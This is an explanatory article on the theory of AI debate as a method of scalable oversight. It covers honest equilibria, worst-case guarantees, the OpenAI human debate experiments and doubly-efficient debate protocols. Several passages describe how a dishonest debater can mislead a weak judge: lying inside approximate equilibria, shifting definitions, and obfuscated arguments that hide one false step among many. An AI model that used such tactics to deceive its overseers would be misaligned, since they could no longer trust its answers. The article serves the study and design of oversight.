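# Honest strategies that beat any opponent versus honest equilibria in AI debate

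## What it means to guarantee that honesty wins

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI models argue about an answer before a weaker judge, the judge picks a winner, and the developer trains both models to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), based on the claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Theorists have since tried to prove versions of that claim using game theory and computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Some of their results show only that two honest debaters would have no reason to change their behaviour, while others, which are much stronger, give an honest debater a way of arguing that wins whatever the opponent does.

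In this literature, an honest debater defends a correct answer or attacks an incorrect one, using the moves that the rules prescribe. "Honest" does not describe what a model believes or intends.

### A debate about a code change

Suppose an AI model writes a large pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase), and its developer wants to reward the model only if the code is right. An expert could read the whole change, but that would take a lot of effort. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which a second model acts as reviewer and claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coding model defends the value by tracing the function on that input step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library, and denies that the library behaves that way. The coding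 model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version. A human then settles the debate by looking up the version number, having read almost none of the code.

A *debate protocol* is the rules by which the two debaters exchange messages and the judge assigns the payoff. The *judge* is a limited verifier who can consult human judgement on small questions. In the mathematics, a *human-judgement oracle* represents the person. It is a black box that takes one small question, such as the one about the library version, and returns yes or no.

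The argument above covered one function, one call and one version number, but the reviewer could have challenged a huge number of others. Irving and colleagues describe all possible arguments as a tree and a single debate as one path through it. The path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose it well. If the reviewer attacks a sound function, the coder will win even though there is a bug elsewhere in the code. Any guarantee about the verdict is therefore partly a guarantee about how the debaters play.

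### Best responses, equilibria and worst cases

Debate in this form is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A strategy specifies what a debater will say after every possible exchange. When the debater is a trained model, the model itself is the strategy. A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In an *approximate equilibrium*, neither player can gain more than a small amount, alpha, by doing so.

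Equilibria matter here because training two debaters against each other pushes each toward whatever would have won more often against its current opponent. If training settles at all, it should settle near a pair of strategies that neither side can improve much. Irving and colleagues hoped that in *all* equilibria both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly.

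A *worst-case guarantee* means that one fixed strategy does well against every possible opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. This definition does not refer to where training ends.

### An honest equilibrium that permits lying

A game with two choices on each side shows why the word "every" matters. Debater A either tells the truth or lies, and debater B either challenges or passes. Debater A scores one point if it lies and B passes, and zero otherwise. The game is zero-sum, so B's payoff is the negative of A's.

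| A's payoff | B challenges | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A tells the truth | 0 | 0 |
| A lies | 0 | 1 |

Start with A telling the truth and B challenging. If A switches to lying, A still gets 0. If B switches to passing, B still gets 0. Neither gains, so this is an equilibrium, and A is honest in it. Now let A lie while B challenges. If A switches to the truth, A again gets 0, and if B switches to passing, B loses a point. This is an equilibrium too. (The two cells in which B passes are not equilibria: a truthful A would switch to lying, and against a lying A the challenge would pay B more.)

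Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of this game, but A may still lie on every question. The honest equilibrium is also the more fragile of the two. Lying never gives A a lower payoff than telling the truth, and if B passes in one debate out of a hundred, A's average payoff per debate is 0.01 from lying and zero from telling the truth. A developer who trained debaters on these payoffs would have no reason to expect honesty, even with a proof that an honest equilibrium exists.

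If A instead loses a point when B challenges a lie, the lower left cell becomes −1 and the others stay the same. Truth with a challenge is still an equilibrium, but lying with a challenge no longer is, because A gains a point by switching to the truth. A never lies in any equilibrium of this game, even when the players can randomise. If A lies with any probability above zero, B's only best response is to challenge every time, and A then scores −1 by lying and 0 by telling the truth.

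In both games, telling the truth guarantees A a payoff of at least 0, whatever B does. In the original game, a B who always challenges also limits a lying A to 0, so honesty has no advantage. With the penalty, the same B limits a lying A to −1, which is less than honesty guarantees.

An approximate equilibrium can include some lying. Suppose alpha is 0.05, A lies in one debate out of ten, and B challenges in three out of four. A lie then earns −1/2 on average, so A's overall payoff is −0.05, and A would gain 0.05 by always telling the truth. B would gain 0.05 by always challenging. Neither gains more than alpha, so this pair of strategies is an approximate equilibrium. One lie in ten is the most that this alpha allows. In larger games too, the amount of lying allowed depends on alpha and on the size of the gap.

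In the repaired game, B earns 0 against an A who never lies, whether B challenges or passes, so B has no incentive to keep challenging. But if B challenges less than half the time, lying becomes profitable for A again. Irving and colleagues worried that this could happen in training, with agents learning to be honest, forgetting how to defend against dishonesty, and then losing to it when it returns.

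### Completeness and soundness

Complexity theorists have a stricter model of what it is to convince a weak judge. In an interactive proof, an idea from 1985, a powerful prover whom nobody trusts exchanges messages with a limited verifier who wants to know whether a statement is true. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study the case in which neural networks play both parts, and they start from the two standard requirements:

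- Completeness: if the statement is true, the verifier accepts it from the honest prover with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε_s, for any prover at all.

The two error rates must add up to less than 1. A verifier who ignored the prover and tossed a coin would have error rates that add up to exactly 1, so the condition rules out conversations that give the verifier no information. Moderate error rates are tolerable because the verifier can repeat the conversation. Suppose a verifier never rejects a true statement and catches a false one half the time in each run, regardless of what happened in earlier runs. Twenty runs then bring the chance of missing a false statement below one in a million.

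Soundness must hold in the worst case, including against provers who break the rules and provers nobody has thought of. Completeness doesn't have to hold against an opponent, because in an ordinary interactive proof nobody argues against a true statement.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines completeness and soundness as conditions that must hold against any opponent. Completeness means that when the claim is true, one fixed honest debater A persuades the judge to accept it with probability at least c, whatever B does. Soundness means that when the claim is false, one fixed honest debater B keeps the probability that the judge accepts it to at most s, whatever A does. The number c must be above one half and s below it. If a debater's payoff is the probability of winning, each condition is a worst-case guarantee, worth at least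 c to an honest A when the claim is true and at least 1 − s to an honest B when it is false.

Hammond and Adam-Day show that equilibria and valid proof systems do not always coincide, so a theorist cannot always prove whichever is easier and infer the other. They consider a game in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. For some problems, this game has a valid proof system, but being an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a valid proof system. The players can be in equilibrium even though some prover could still fool the verifier.

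### Four questions to put to a theorem

Theorems about debate differ in which side has the guarantee, which opponents it holds against, how much computation is involved, and whether it holds on every question or only on average.

Completeness or soundness is easy to guarantee alone, since a judge can get perfect completeness by approving every code change or perfect soundness by rejecting every one. A useful protocol needs both, but the two need not be equally strong or rest on the same conditions. In the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let an honest coder win only with arguments that do not hinge on small changes in the probabilities of their parts, a condition they call stability. The debater who attacks a false claim needs no such condition. They defend this asymmetry by arguing that when stability fails, the protocol rejects some true claims but still lets no false ones through,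 so it becomes less useful but stays safe.

A guarantee that honesty wins can cover every possible opponent, only models much like the honest one, or something in between. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) allowed the dishonest debater unlimited computing time. A theorem that covers only opponents below some level of power has to be checked again whenever the opponent improves, and in debate training the opponent is a model that the developer is trying to improve.

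The honest debater's computing power also matters, because a winning strategy is useless to a debater who cannot carry it out. In Go, under scoring rules that exclude draws, one of the two players has a strategy that beats every opponent, but nobody knows what it is on a full-sized board. The 2018 theorem similarly guarantees a winning strategy without showing that a debater with limited computing power could carry it out, because it assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. The 2023 definition requires honest debaters to run in polynomial time, meaning that the time they need grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

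A guarantee can cover every question or only the average question, and the difference is again easiest to see with code. Hammond and Adam-Day imagine a trusted but weak verifier that checks programs from a stronger model. If the developer trains the verifier to minimise its expected error, it will probably be right about the next program, but some incorrect programs may fool it reliably. If the developer minimises the worst-case error instead, no program should have more than a small chance of fooling it. An average error rate of 1 per cent over 10,000 code changes means 100 wrong verdicts, which could all be on changes to the payment system. The average can also shift when the mix of questions changes.

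### One strategy for all opponents, or one for each

Two theorems can match on most of these questions and still differ in the order of two phrases. For example, "there is a reviewer who beats every dishonest coder" implies "for every dishonest coder there is a reviewer who beats them", since the same reviewer works in each case, but the second statement does not imply the first.

Suppose a coder hides a bug in one of ten files, and a reviewer has time to open only one. For each coder, some reviewer strategy is certain to win, namely opening the file with the bug. No single strategy is certain to win against every coder, because even a reviewer who chooses at random opens some file with probability at most one in ten, and a coder who hides the bug there escapes at least nine times out of ten. A strategy chosen for a particular coder can therefore guarantee a win, while the best that one strategy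 can guarantee against all coders is a 10 per cent chance of winning.

The gap closes if the coder also has to randomise. A coder who picks the file uniformly at random limits every reviewer to 10 per cent, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two orders always give the same value in a finite zero-sum game when both players may randomise freely. The theorem is of limited help to debate theory because it establishes only that a single randomised strategy exists, and such a strategy may take far more computing power to find or run than the separate replies that go into it.

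The order of the quantifiers already mattered in the original proposal. Irving and colleagues write a two-round debate as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means there is an opening statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge H sides with the opener on question q. If the quantifiers were reversed, the opener would hear each objection before choosing what to say, which is much easier. The main theorem in the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues contains both orders. The honest coder has one strategy that does well against all opponents of any size. For each strategy of the coder, some reviewer does well against it on average, so the reviewer may have to change whenever the coder does.

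Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider this a real weakness and offer a protocol that removes it. In their protocol, an honest reviewer follows one prescribed procedure against every coder, and the guarantee holds on each individual question. They call such a strategy dominant. They write that dominant strategies are much more stable and tractable to train in practice than strategies in which the reviewer's winning reply depends on the coder. That is plausible, since a fixed procedure gives the reviewer a fixed target to learn, but their theorems do not establish this prediction about training.

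## 2018 to 2020: honesty wins if debaters have unlimited computing power

The first theorem about debate gives a single strategy that beats every opponent. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under whom optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory limited to some fixed power of the question's size. Time is unlimited, so the computer can run for exponentially long. Examples include working out who wins a game of Go with a cap on the number of turns, and simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps, as long as its state stays small.

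A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle only the problems in P. If a model supplies evidence and nobody opposes it, the judge can also settle problems in NP, where an answer may be hard to find but is easy to check, like a completed sudoku. If an opponent can reply, the judge can settle still more problems, and most complexity theorists believe that each extra reply adds problems that shorter debates can't settle. When the number of replies can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could work out the winner without any debaters by playing through every possible debate in turn, reusing the same memory.

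### The proof by alternating moves

The proof starts from the textbook result that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can write "the answer to q is yes" as a formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …), where H runs in polynomial time and the number of variables is polynomial. H serves as the judge. Alice argues for yes and chooses the variables marked ∃ ("there is"), and Bob argues for no and chooses the ones marked ∀ ("for every").

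If the answer is yes, the formula is true, so some x₀ keeps the rest of it true whatever x₁ is. Alice plays that x₀. Whatever Bob replies, what remains is a shorter true formula that again begins with ∃, so Alice can repeat the process until the variables run out and H returns yes. If the answer is no, every x₀ leaves Bob some x₁ that keeps the formula false, and he wins by playing such a value every round.

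The debater on the true side therefore always wins, whatever the opponent does, by following one fixed strategy. In terms of completeness and soundness, c is 1 and s is 0. The verdict is also right in every equilibrium, because a debater who can force a win would abandon any strategy that did not win. Board games work the same way. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey treat two-player zero-sum games in general as debates about who wins them.

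Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are up to some number, and then how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until a single number is left. Suppose she claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six:

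| Range in dispute | Primes in it | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 to 16 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

The judge checks that Alice's halves add up at each step, tests whether 15 is prime, and gives the win to Bob. Each round halves the range, so a debate about all numbers of up to 200 bits takes only 200 rounds.

### How little the judge has to read

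The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of the question and transcript that a judge must read, and calls the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity. Suppose the answer is the output of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts or gives the number of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, that is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

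The judge's own computation is also a circuit, so the debaters can argue about it in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint for each question length. They also prove that the judge needs at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on every bit of the question. Their figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit question matches this minimum. The number of bits that suffices depends on the size of the judge's circuit. With n³ gates it would be about 63, still a tiny fraction of the question.

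These results do not bound how much computation the honest debaters need. The model gives debaters unlimited computing power, and the paper lists debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. This hardly matters for a circuit with a million gates, which each debater need only evaluate once, but for the hard problems in PSPACE the honest side still has to play the 2018 strategy.

### What the winning strategy costs

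In the prime-counting debate, Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows how many primes it contains. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes with up to n bits takes about 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 200, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years, even though a person could read the debate's transcript in an afternoon. For PSPACE problems in general, nobody knows a much better way to find the winning move than searching an exponentially large tree.

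Irving and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the complexity arguments "analogies only". They hoped that trained models would have clever shortcuts of their own, and that debate would reward the models for using them honestly.

If the debaters can use only strategies that a computer could run, the strategy in the proof may not be available, and then neither debater can switch to it. *Writeup*, an early 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on their work at OpenAI, gives a counting example that shows how a lie can then survive. Both debaters know the exact total for one large range and can count small blocks exactly, but they have only good estimates for anything in between. Alice adds a small error k to the total and spreads it evenly over the two halves. Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half is worse, so he picks one at random, and on average the half he picks contains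 half of the error.

Suppose k is 8 and the range consists of 1,024 small blocks, about eight of which contain an error. After ten rounds the debate reaches one block, and Bob has less than a 1 per cent chance of landing on one with an error. If he has no better way of choosing than guessing, then Alice's lying and Bob's guessing form an approximate equilibrium with alpha at about 0.01, even though both know she is lying. Bob cannot gain more than that by switching to any other strategy available to him, and neither can Alice, who already wins 99 debates in 100.

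### Debates between people

The same OpenAI team spent the second half of 2019 running debates between people. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but not much mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube has a large air bubble in it, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. One debater defended the right answer and another a wrong one, and a judge who knew less physics had to choose. The team aimed for judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

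Free-text debates fell far short of ensuring that honesty wins. Crowd workers judged the first ones and rushed through them. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. Each debater makes an argument of two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the last round decides the winner.

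This made it harder to dodge a question but easier to exploit ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over the side of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the displacement of the ice and air together does not. The dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone if the opponent attacked the claim about displacement, and the ice and air together if the opponent attacked the claim about spilling.

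The team's remedy was cross-examination. The rules save a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot fit its definition to the attack. (Nobody can copy a person, so human debaters had to go back to an earlier point in the debate, or let a teammate who had seen only the early rounds answer for them.)

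Cross-examination also extends the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose proofs may be exponentially long, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a computation in which every intermediate state is too big to write into the transcript. Bob can ask copies of Alice from the start of the debate for any single bit of any state. If the copies answer consistently, Alice has in effect committed to a full record of the computation, and Bob can go straight to a wrong step. If they don't, he asks for the same bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, uses this idea formally.

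Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, because a debater must agree with copies of itself while staying unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy. If they are right, theorems about equilibria would not apply to this game.

This work is limited as evidence. The team gave up comparing judges' accuracy with baselines so that it could change the rules quickly, and it tested most of the changes on its own members. It listed ways in which debates go wrong but did not measure how often any of them happen.

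### Obfuscated arguments

None of the rule changes fixed one problem, which Elizabeth Barnes ran into while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She believed that without friction the two jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she argued from Bernoulli's principle that the pressures differ, so the jets must reach different distances. On the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where the error was.

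Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (December 2020). An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can efficiently locate.

The standard example is a number x that is the product of two huge primes nobody has written down. The Miller-Rabin primality test picks a random number, raises it to a large power and computes the remainder after dividing by x. If x were prime, the remainder would fit a certain pattern. For a composite x, at least three quarters of the choices break the pattern, so a few dozen tries make it practically certain that x is composite, without revealing its factors.

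In the version in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on prover-estimator debate, Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers below x into q intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor of x. The smaller factor is at most the square root of x, so she only needs to cover the numbers up to there, and then exactly one of her q claims is false. If x is 8,633, which is 89 × 97, Alice can use nine intervals, from 2–10 up to 81–92, and only the last claim is false. This x is small enough that Bob finds 89 by trial division and wins.

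With a number of 2,048 bits he cannot. He runs the primality test and knows that Alice is lying, but the rules require him to choose an interval. Alice divides the interval he picks into smaller ones, and so on. With ten intervals at each level, it takes about 300 levels to get down to a single candidate. If Bob guesses, he has to guess right every time, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. If he had a reliable way of choosing, he would have a way of factoring x, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody having one. Irving and colleagues had warned that debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength. Equal strength doesn't help Bob here, because Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. (Prover-estimator debate lets him give a probability for each interval instead of choosing one.)

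A natural response is to let Bob present the primality test as his own argument, with a proof that the test works. In the debate Barnes and Christiano consider, Alice can then copy his complaint by saying that she is sure one step of his proof is wrong but doesn't know which. Every step of Bob's proof is correct, but so are almost all the steps of Alice's argument, so a judge can tell them apart only by checking a great many steps.

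They do not think this particular example would defeat a real debate. A judge could learn that factoring is hard and that proofs about primality tests are not, and treat Alice's silence about the factor accordingly. But they worry that a liar can easily build such arguments without cryptography. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The liar then defends each assertion in the same way, using a fresh uncertain statement, and again exactly one of the resulting claims is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

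Barnes and Christiano believed that a debater could build arguments of this type for every physics question they had studied. The honest arguments were not much easier to judge. Two they wrote out had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. The judge needs to be this sure because small chances of error compound. If each of 30 independent steps has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the whole argument holds with a probability of about 74 per cent. At 4 per cent per step, that probability falls to 29 per cent, but a person judging one step about buoyancy can hardly tell whether it is 99 or 96 per cent likely to be right.

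They concluded that the results for PSPACE and NEXP had made them too optimistic. If debaters run in polynomial time, they wrote, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins. The debaters would have to write out an argument short enough to check in full, or rely on one so robust that it fails only if many of its steps fail. They offered this as an analogy rather than a theorem, and it describes the rules they had at the time. They also pointed out that an expert who is rightly 90 per cent confident often could not write down a complete argument for a layperson in a reasonable time.

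### When honesty is the only equilibrium

Abram Demski and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, argued about which arguments have refutations at all and how that affects the equilibria. This is a more basic question than obfuscation, which concerns refutations that exist but that nobody can find. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it, and that bad defeaters have defeaters too. He proposes scoring a debate move by move. A convincing refutation earns one point and takes two from the opponent, who loses nothing further by conceding.

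The scores are unequal to make conceding attractive. Suppose the debate ends after each move with probability p, and the opponent refutes every lie it still can. If a player lost only one point when refuted, a lie would earn 1 and then lose 1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected value would be p, which is more than the 0 from conceding. With a loss of two points, the expected value is 1 − 2(1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the lie is worth −0.8 instead of 0.1. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but Demski notes that it may not be the only one. If true arguments also have replies that fool the judge, a player facing unknown opponents cannot tell whether honesty is safer than lying.

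Shah replied that ordinary zero-sum scoring, with one winner at the end, already makes honesty an equilibrium for whoever moves first. He imagined a finite tree of subquestions in which a person can check every step. The first player states the true answer and the subanswers that support it. The opponent has to concede or dispute one of the subanswers. The first player supports the disputed subanswer in the same way, and eventually they reach a step that the judge can check. The first player always wins, so no other strategy could do better. Demski objected that an opponent might dispute nothing and instead build a rival argument that never ends. The strategy therefore depends on rules that force each side to answer the other, which Shah was assuming.

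According to Shah, honesty is the *unique* equilibrium when true arguments eventually leave the liar with no convincing reply and the debate is long enough to reach that point. If every argument, true or false, has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honest play from dishonest play, and Shah argued that no way of scoring the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only equilibrium. Between these two cases, some dishonest strategies do as well as honesty on some questions.

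Demski accepted most of this. He added a note to his post saying that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring rule. He still thought the zero-sum equilibrium very weak, because a second player facing a true answer loses nothing by lying instead of conceding. He also preferred a milder assumption than Shah's, that convincing replies to true arguments may always exist but are harder to find during training. Reaching the honest equilibrium would then depend on the training process, since the game itself would not rule out the others.

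Shah's argument also requires the honest player to be able to find the refutations, as he made explicit when Demski questioned his wording. In the factoring debate, a single number would completely refute Alice's claim, but Bob cannot find it.

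## 2023: doubly-efficient debate, where an efficient honest debater beats every opponent

In the factoring debate, refuting Alice's lie takes far more work than telling it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate by limiting each debate to the outcome of a procedure that an honest debater could carry out from start to finish, such as a long review of a contract. Disputing the outcome never takes much more work than carrying out the procedure again. They proved that in these debates, an honest debater with a realistic amount of computing power has a strategy that wins against every opponent, even one with unlimited computing power.

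### The definition

The procedure is a program M that runs for T steps and can put questions to the human-judgement oracle. In practice, M could be a list of plain-language instructions, and the oracle a person who says whether one clause of a contract contradicts another. The right answer to a question x is defined as what M would output if it were run with real human answers. L is the set of questions for which that output is yes.

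A protocol consists of three programs. A is the prescribed strategy for Alice, who argues for yes, B is the prescribed strategy for Bob, who argues for no, and V is the judge. A and B run in time P_time, while V runs in time V_time and asks the oracle q questions. In symbols, the completeness and soundness conditions of the paper's Definition 4.1, with c above one half and s below it, are:

- Completeness: if x ∈ L, then for every B′, P[V accepts when A debates B′] ≥ c.
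- Soundness: if x ∉ L, then for every A′, P[V accepts when A′ debates B] ≤ s.

The opponents A′ and B′ have no time limit, but A and B do, and the protocol fixes A and B in advance.

A debate is *doubly efficient* if both the honest debaters and the judge are efficient. P_time must be polynomial in the length of x. V_time may grow at most linearly with the lengths of x and an oracle question, and q should ideally be constant.

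When the judge calls the oracle, a person answers. When a debater calls it, the debater predicts what a person would say and may misreport that prediction. The human labour per training debate therefore depends only on q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to keep running the debate after training, but without people. The user would trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

### Origins in delegated computation

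The definition adapts earlier work on *delegated computation*, in which a weak computer gives a job to a powerful but untrusted one and must check the result without repeating the job. In the SETI@home project, for example, volunteers' computers scanned radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, and a malicious volunteer could have falsely reported that a recording contained nothing.

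Complexity theorists had usually allowed the honest prover unlimited computing power. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 paper, studied honest provers with limited computing power, which they called "muggles". Their honest prover needs time polynomial in the size of the computation. If the computation splits into many parts that can run in parallel, the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. A cheating prover may still have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept this combination of an efficient honest prover, a much faster verifier and a cheater with unlimited computing power.

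Delegating computation to several servers is closer to debate. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) describe a client who gives the same job to several servers and is certain to determine the correct answer if at least one is honest. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the computation's length. The researchers built a prototype for Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers. A developer who trains two debaters cannot assume that at least one is honest, as this client does, and relies instead on the reward for winning to make honest play attractive.

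### Why a single prover is not enough

One prover can convince a fast verifier without a second model trained to argue back, but the best-known protocols for this are algebraic. They rewrite the computation as equations between polynomials and test the equations at random points, where a false result will almost certainly fail. This requires a formula for every step of the computation, and nobody has a formula for a person's judgement.

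A cleverer protocol would not solve this problem in general. Without an oracle, a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that this theorem fails for almost all oracles. With those oracles, some claims have no single-prover protocol, including some that a single counterexample would refute.

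Suppose, for example, that a model claims a lawyer would accept all 10,000 sentences of a draft contract, but one sentence is bad. A judge who asks a lawyer about 100 sentences chosen at random will miss the bad one 99 per cent of the time. The model can add assurances about the other 9,900, but the judge can test them only by asking the lawyer. An opponent can name the bad sentence, and the judge then needs to ask the lawyer only about that one.

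Chang and colleagues' result concerns oracles whose answers are random and unrelated to each other. It rules out a general theorem for all black boxes, but human judgements have patterns, so it doesn't show that every single-prover method must fail with people. Some work from 2026 does obtain single-prover guarantees with human judgement. Randomness is not the only obstacle, however, because Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, proved several more impossibility results for what they call natural oracles.

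### Ten rounds to one disputed step

The simplest protocol in the 2023 paper, used to prove Theorem 5.1, works by repeated halving, like the prime-counting debate. A *configuration* is a snapshot of everything needed to resume M from a given moment, including the contents of its memory.

Suppose M runs for 1,024 steps. Alice states a final configuration in which the output is yes, and then the configuration after step 512. Bob says which half of the run is false. Alice states the configuration in the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and after ten rounds the part in dispute is a single step. The judge checks that all the configurations Alice stated are valid and carries out that one step. If the step is a question to the oracle, the judge asks a person for the answer. Alice wins if the result matches the configuration she stated for the end of that step.

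Now suppose the right answer is no, and Alice gets a yes by falsifying step 700 and continuing correctly from there. Her snapshots are right up to step 699 and wrong afterwards:

| Round | Alice's snapshot | Right or wrong | Steps that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | after step 512 | right | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | after step 768 | wrong | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | after step 640 | right | 641 to 768 |
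| 4 | after step 704 | wrong | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | after step 672 | right | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | after step 688 | right | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | after step 696 | right | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | after step 700 | wrong | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | after step 698 | right | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | after step 699 | right | 700 |

The judge carries out step 700 from Alice's own snapshot, gets a different result and gives the win to Bob. (The printed protocol contains a slip: it continues the debate in the half that Bob accepts, whereas the proof needs the half that he disputes.)

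Alice can invent each snapshot after hearing Bob's last choice, and she can take as long as she likes, but this doesn't help her defend a false claim. Suppose she falsely claims that running M for t steps from configuration z leads to z′, and she names a as the middle configuration. If M really went from z to a in the first half and from a to z′ in the second, it would go from z to z′ in t steps, and her claim would be true. So at least one half is false, whichever a she names. Bob finds a false half by running M from z and from a, and disputes it. After ten rounds Alice is defending a false claim about one step, and the judge can see that it is false. This proves soundness, with s equal to 0.

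Completeness is easier to prove. If the right answer is yes, Alice runs M once and always states the true configuration. Each of the 1,024 paths Bob can choose through the debate ends at a step that M really takes, so Alice wins on every path and c is 1. Unlimited computing power doesn't help Bob, because all he can do is choose halves.

Both debaters can be honest with little computation. Alice runs M for 1,024 steps. Even if Bob recomputes both halves in every round, he runs 1,024 steps in the first round, 512 in the next, and so on, 2,046 in total. In general, the honest debaters need time of order T log T, where the logarithm covers the bookkeeping for each step. Bob only repeats work that M itself does, whereas in the prime-counting debate he needed a total that he had no fast way of computing.

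The judge needs time of order S log T, where S is the amount of memory that M uses, and queries the oracle at most once. A run of a billion steps takes 30 rounds. The best single-prover protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite takes time that grows with the square of S and does not work with a black-box oracle. But S can be large. If M reviews a contract, every snapshot may contain the whole contract and M's notes, so checking ten snapshots could be more work than reading the contract.

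### Cross-examination and a complete written record

To avoid reading the snapshots, Brown-Cohen and colleagues added cross-examination to the formal model. The OpenAI team had already introduced it in its debates between people. In Definition 5.2, each debater and the judge can question copies of the debaters that do not communicate with each other, and the judge can read selected parts of the transcript. A developer can easily create such copies of a language model by running it several times, or by questioning it again with the earlier messages removed from its context.

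The protocol for Theorem 5.3 is much like the debate about the gates of a circuit. Alice writes out the complete record of M's run, with one entry for each step. Bob names an entry he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and checks whether the disputed one follows from the others, asking the oracle one question if necessary.

If the right answer is yes, every entry in an honest Alice's record follows from earlier ones, so no challenge from Bob can succeed. If the right answer is no, a record that ends in yes must differ from the true run. Bob runs M and points to the first difference. All earlier entries match the true run, so this one cannot follow from them, and the judge rejects it. Bob's strategy works however Alice produced the record. The honest debater always wins, again with c = 1 and s = 0.

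The debaters again need time of order T log T. The judge needs time of order l log T, where l is the length of an oracle question, and this no longer depends on M's memory use. The judge therefore needs only about 1.5 times as long for a run of a billion steps as for a run of a million.

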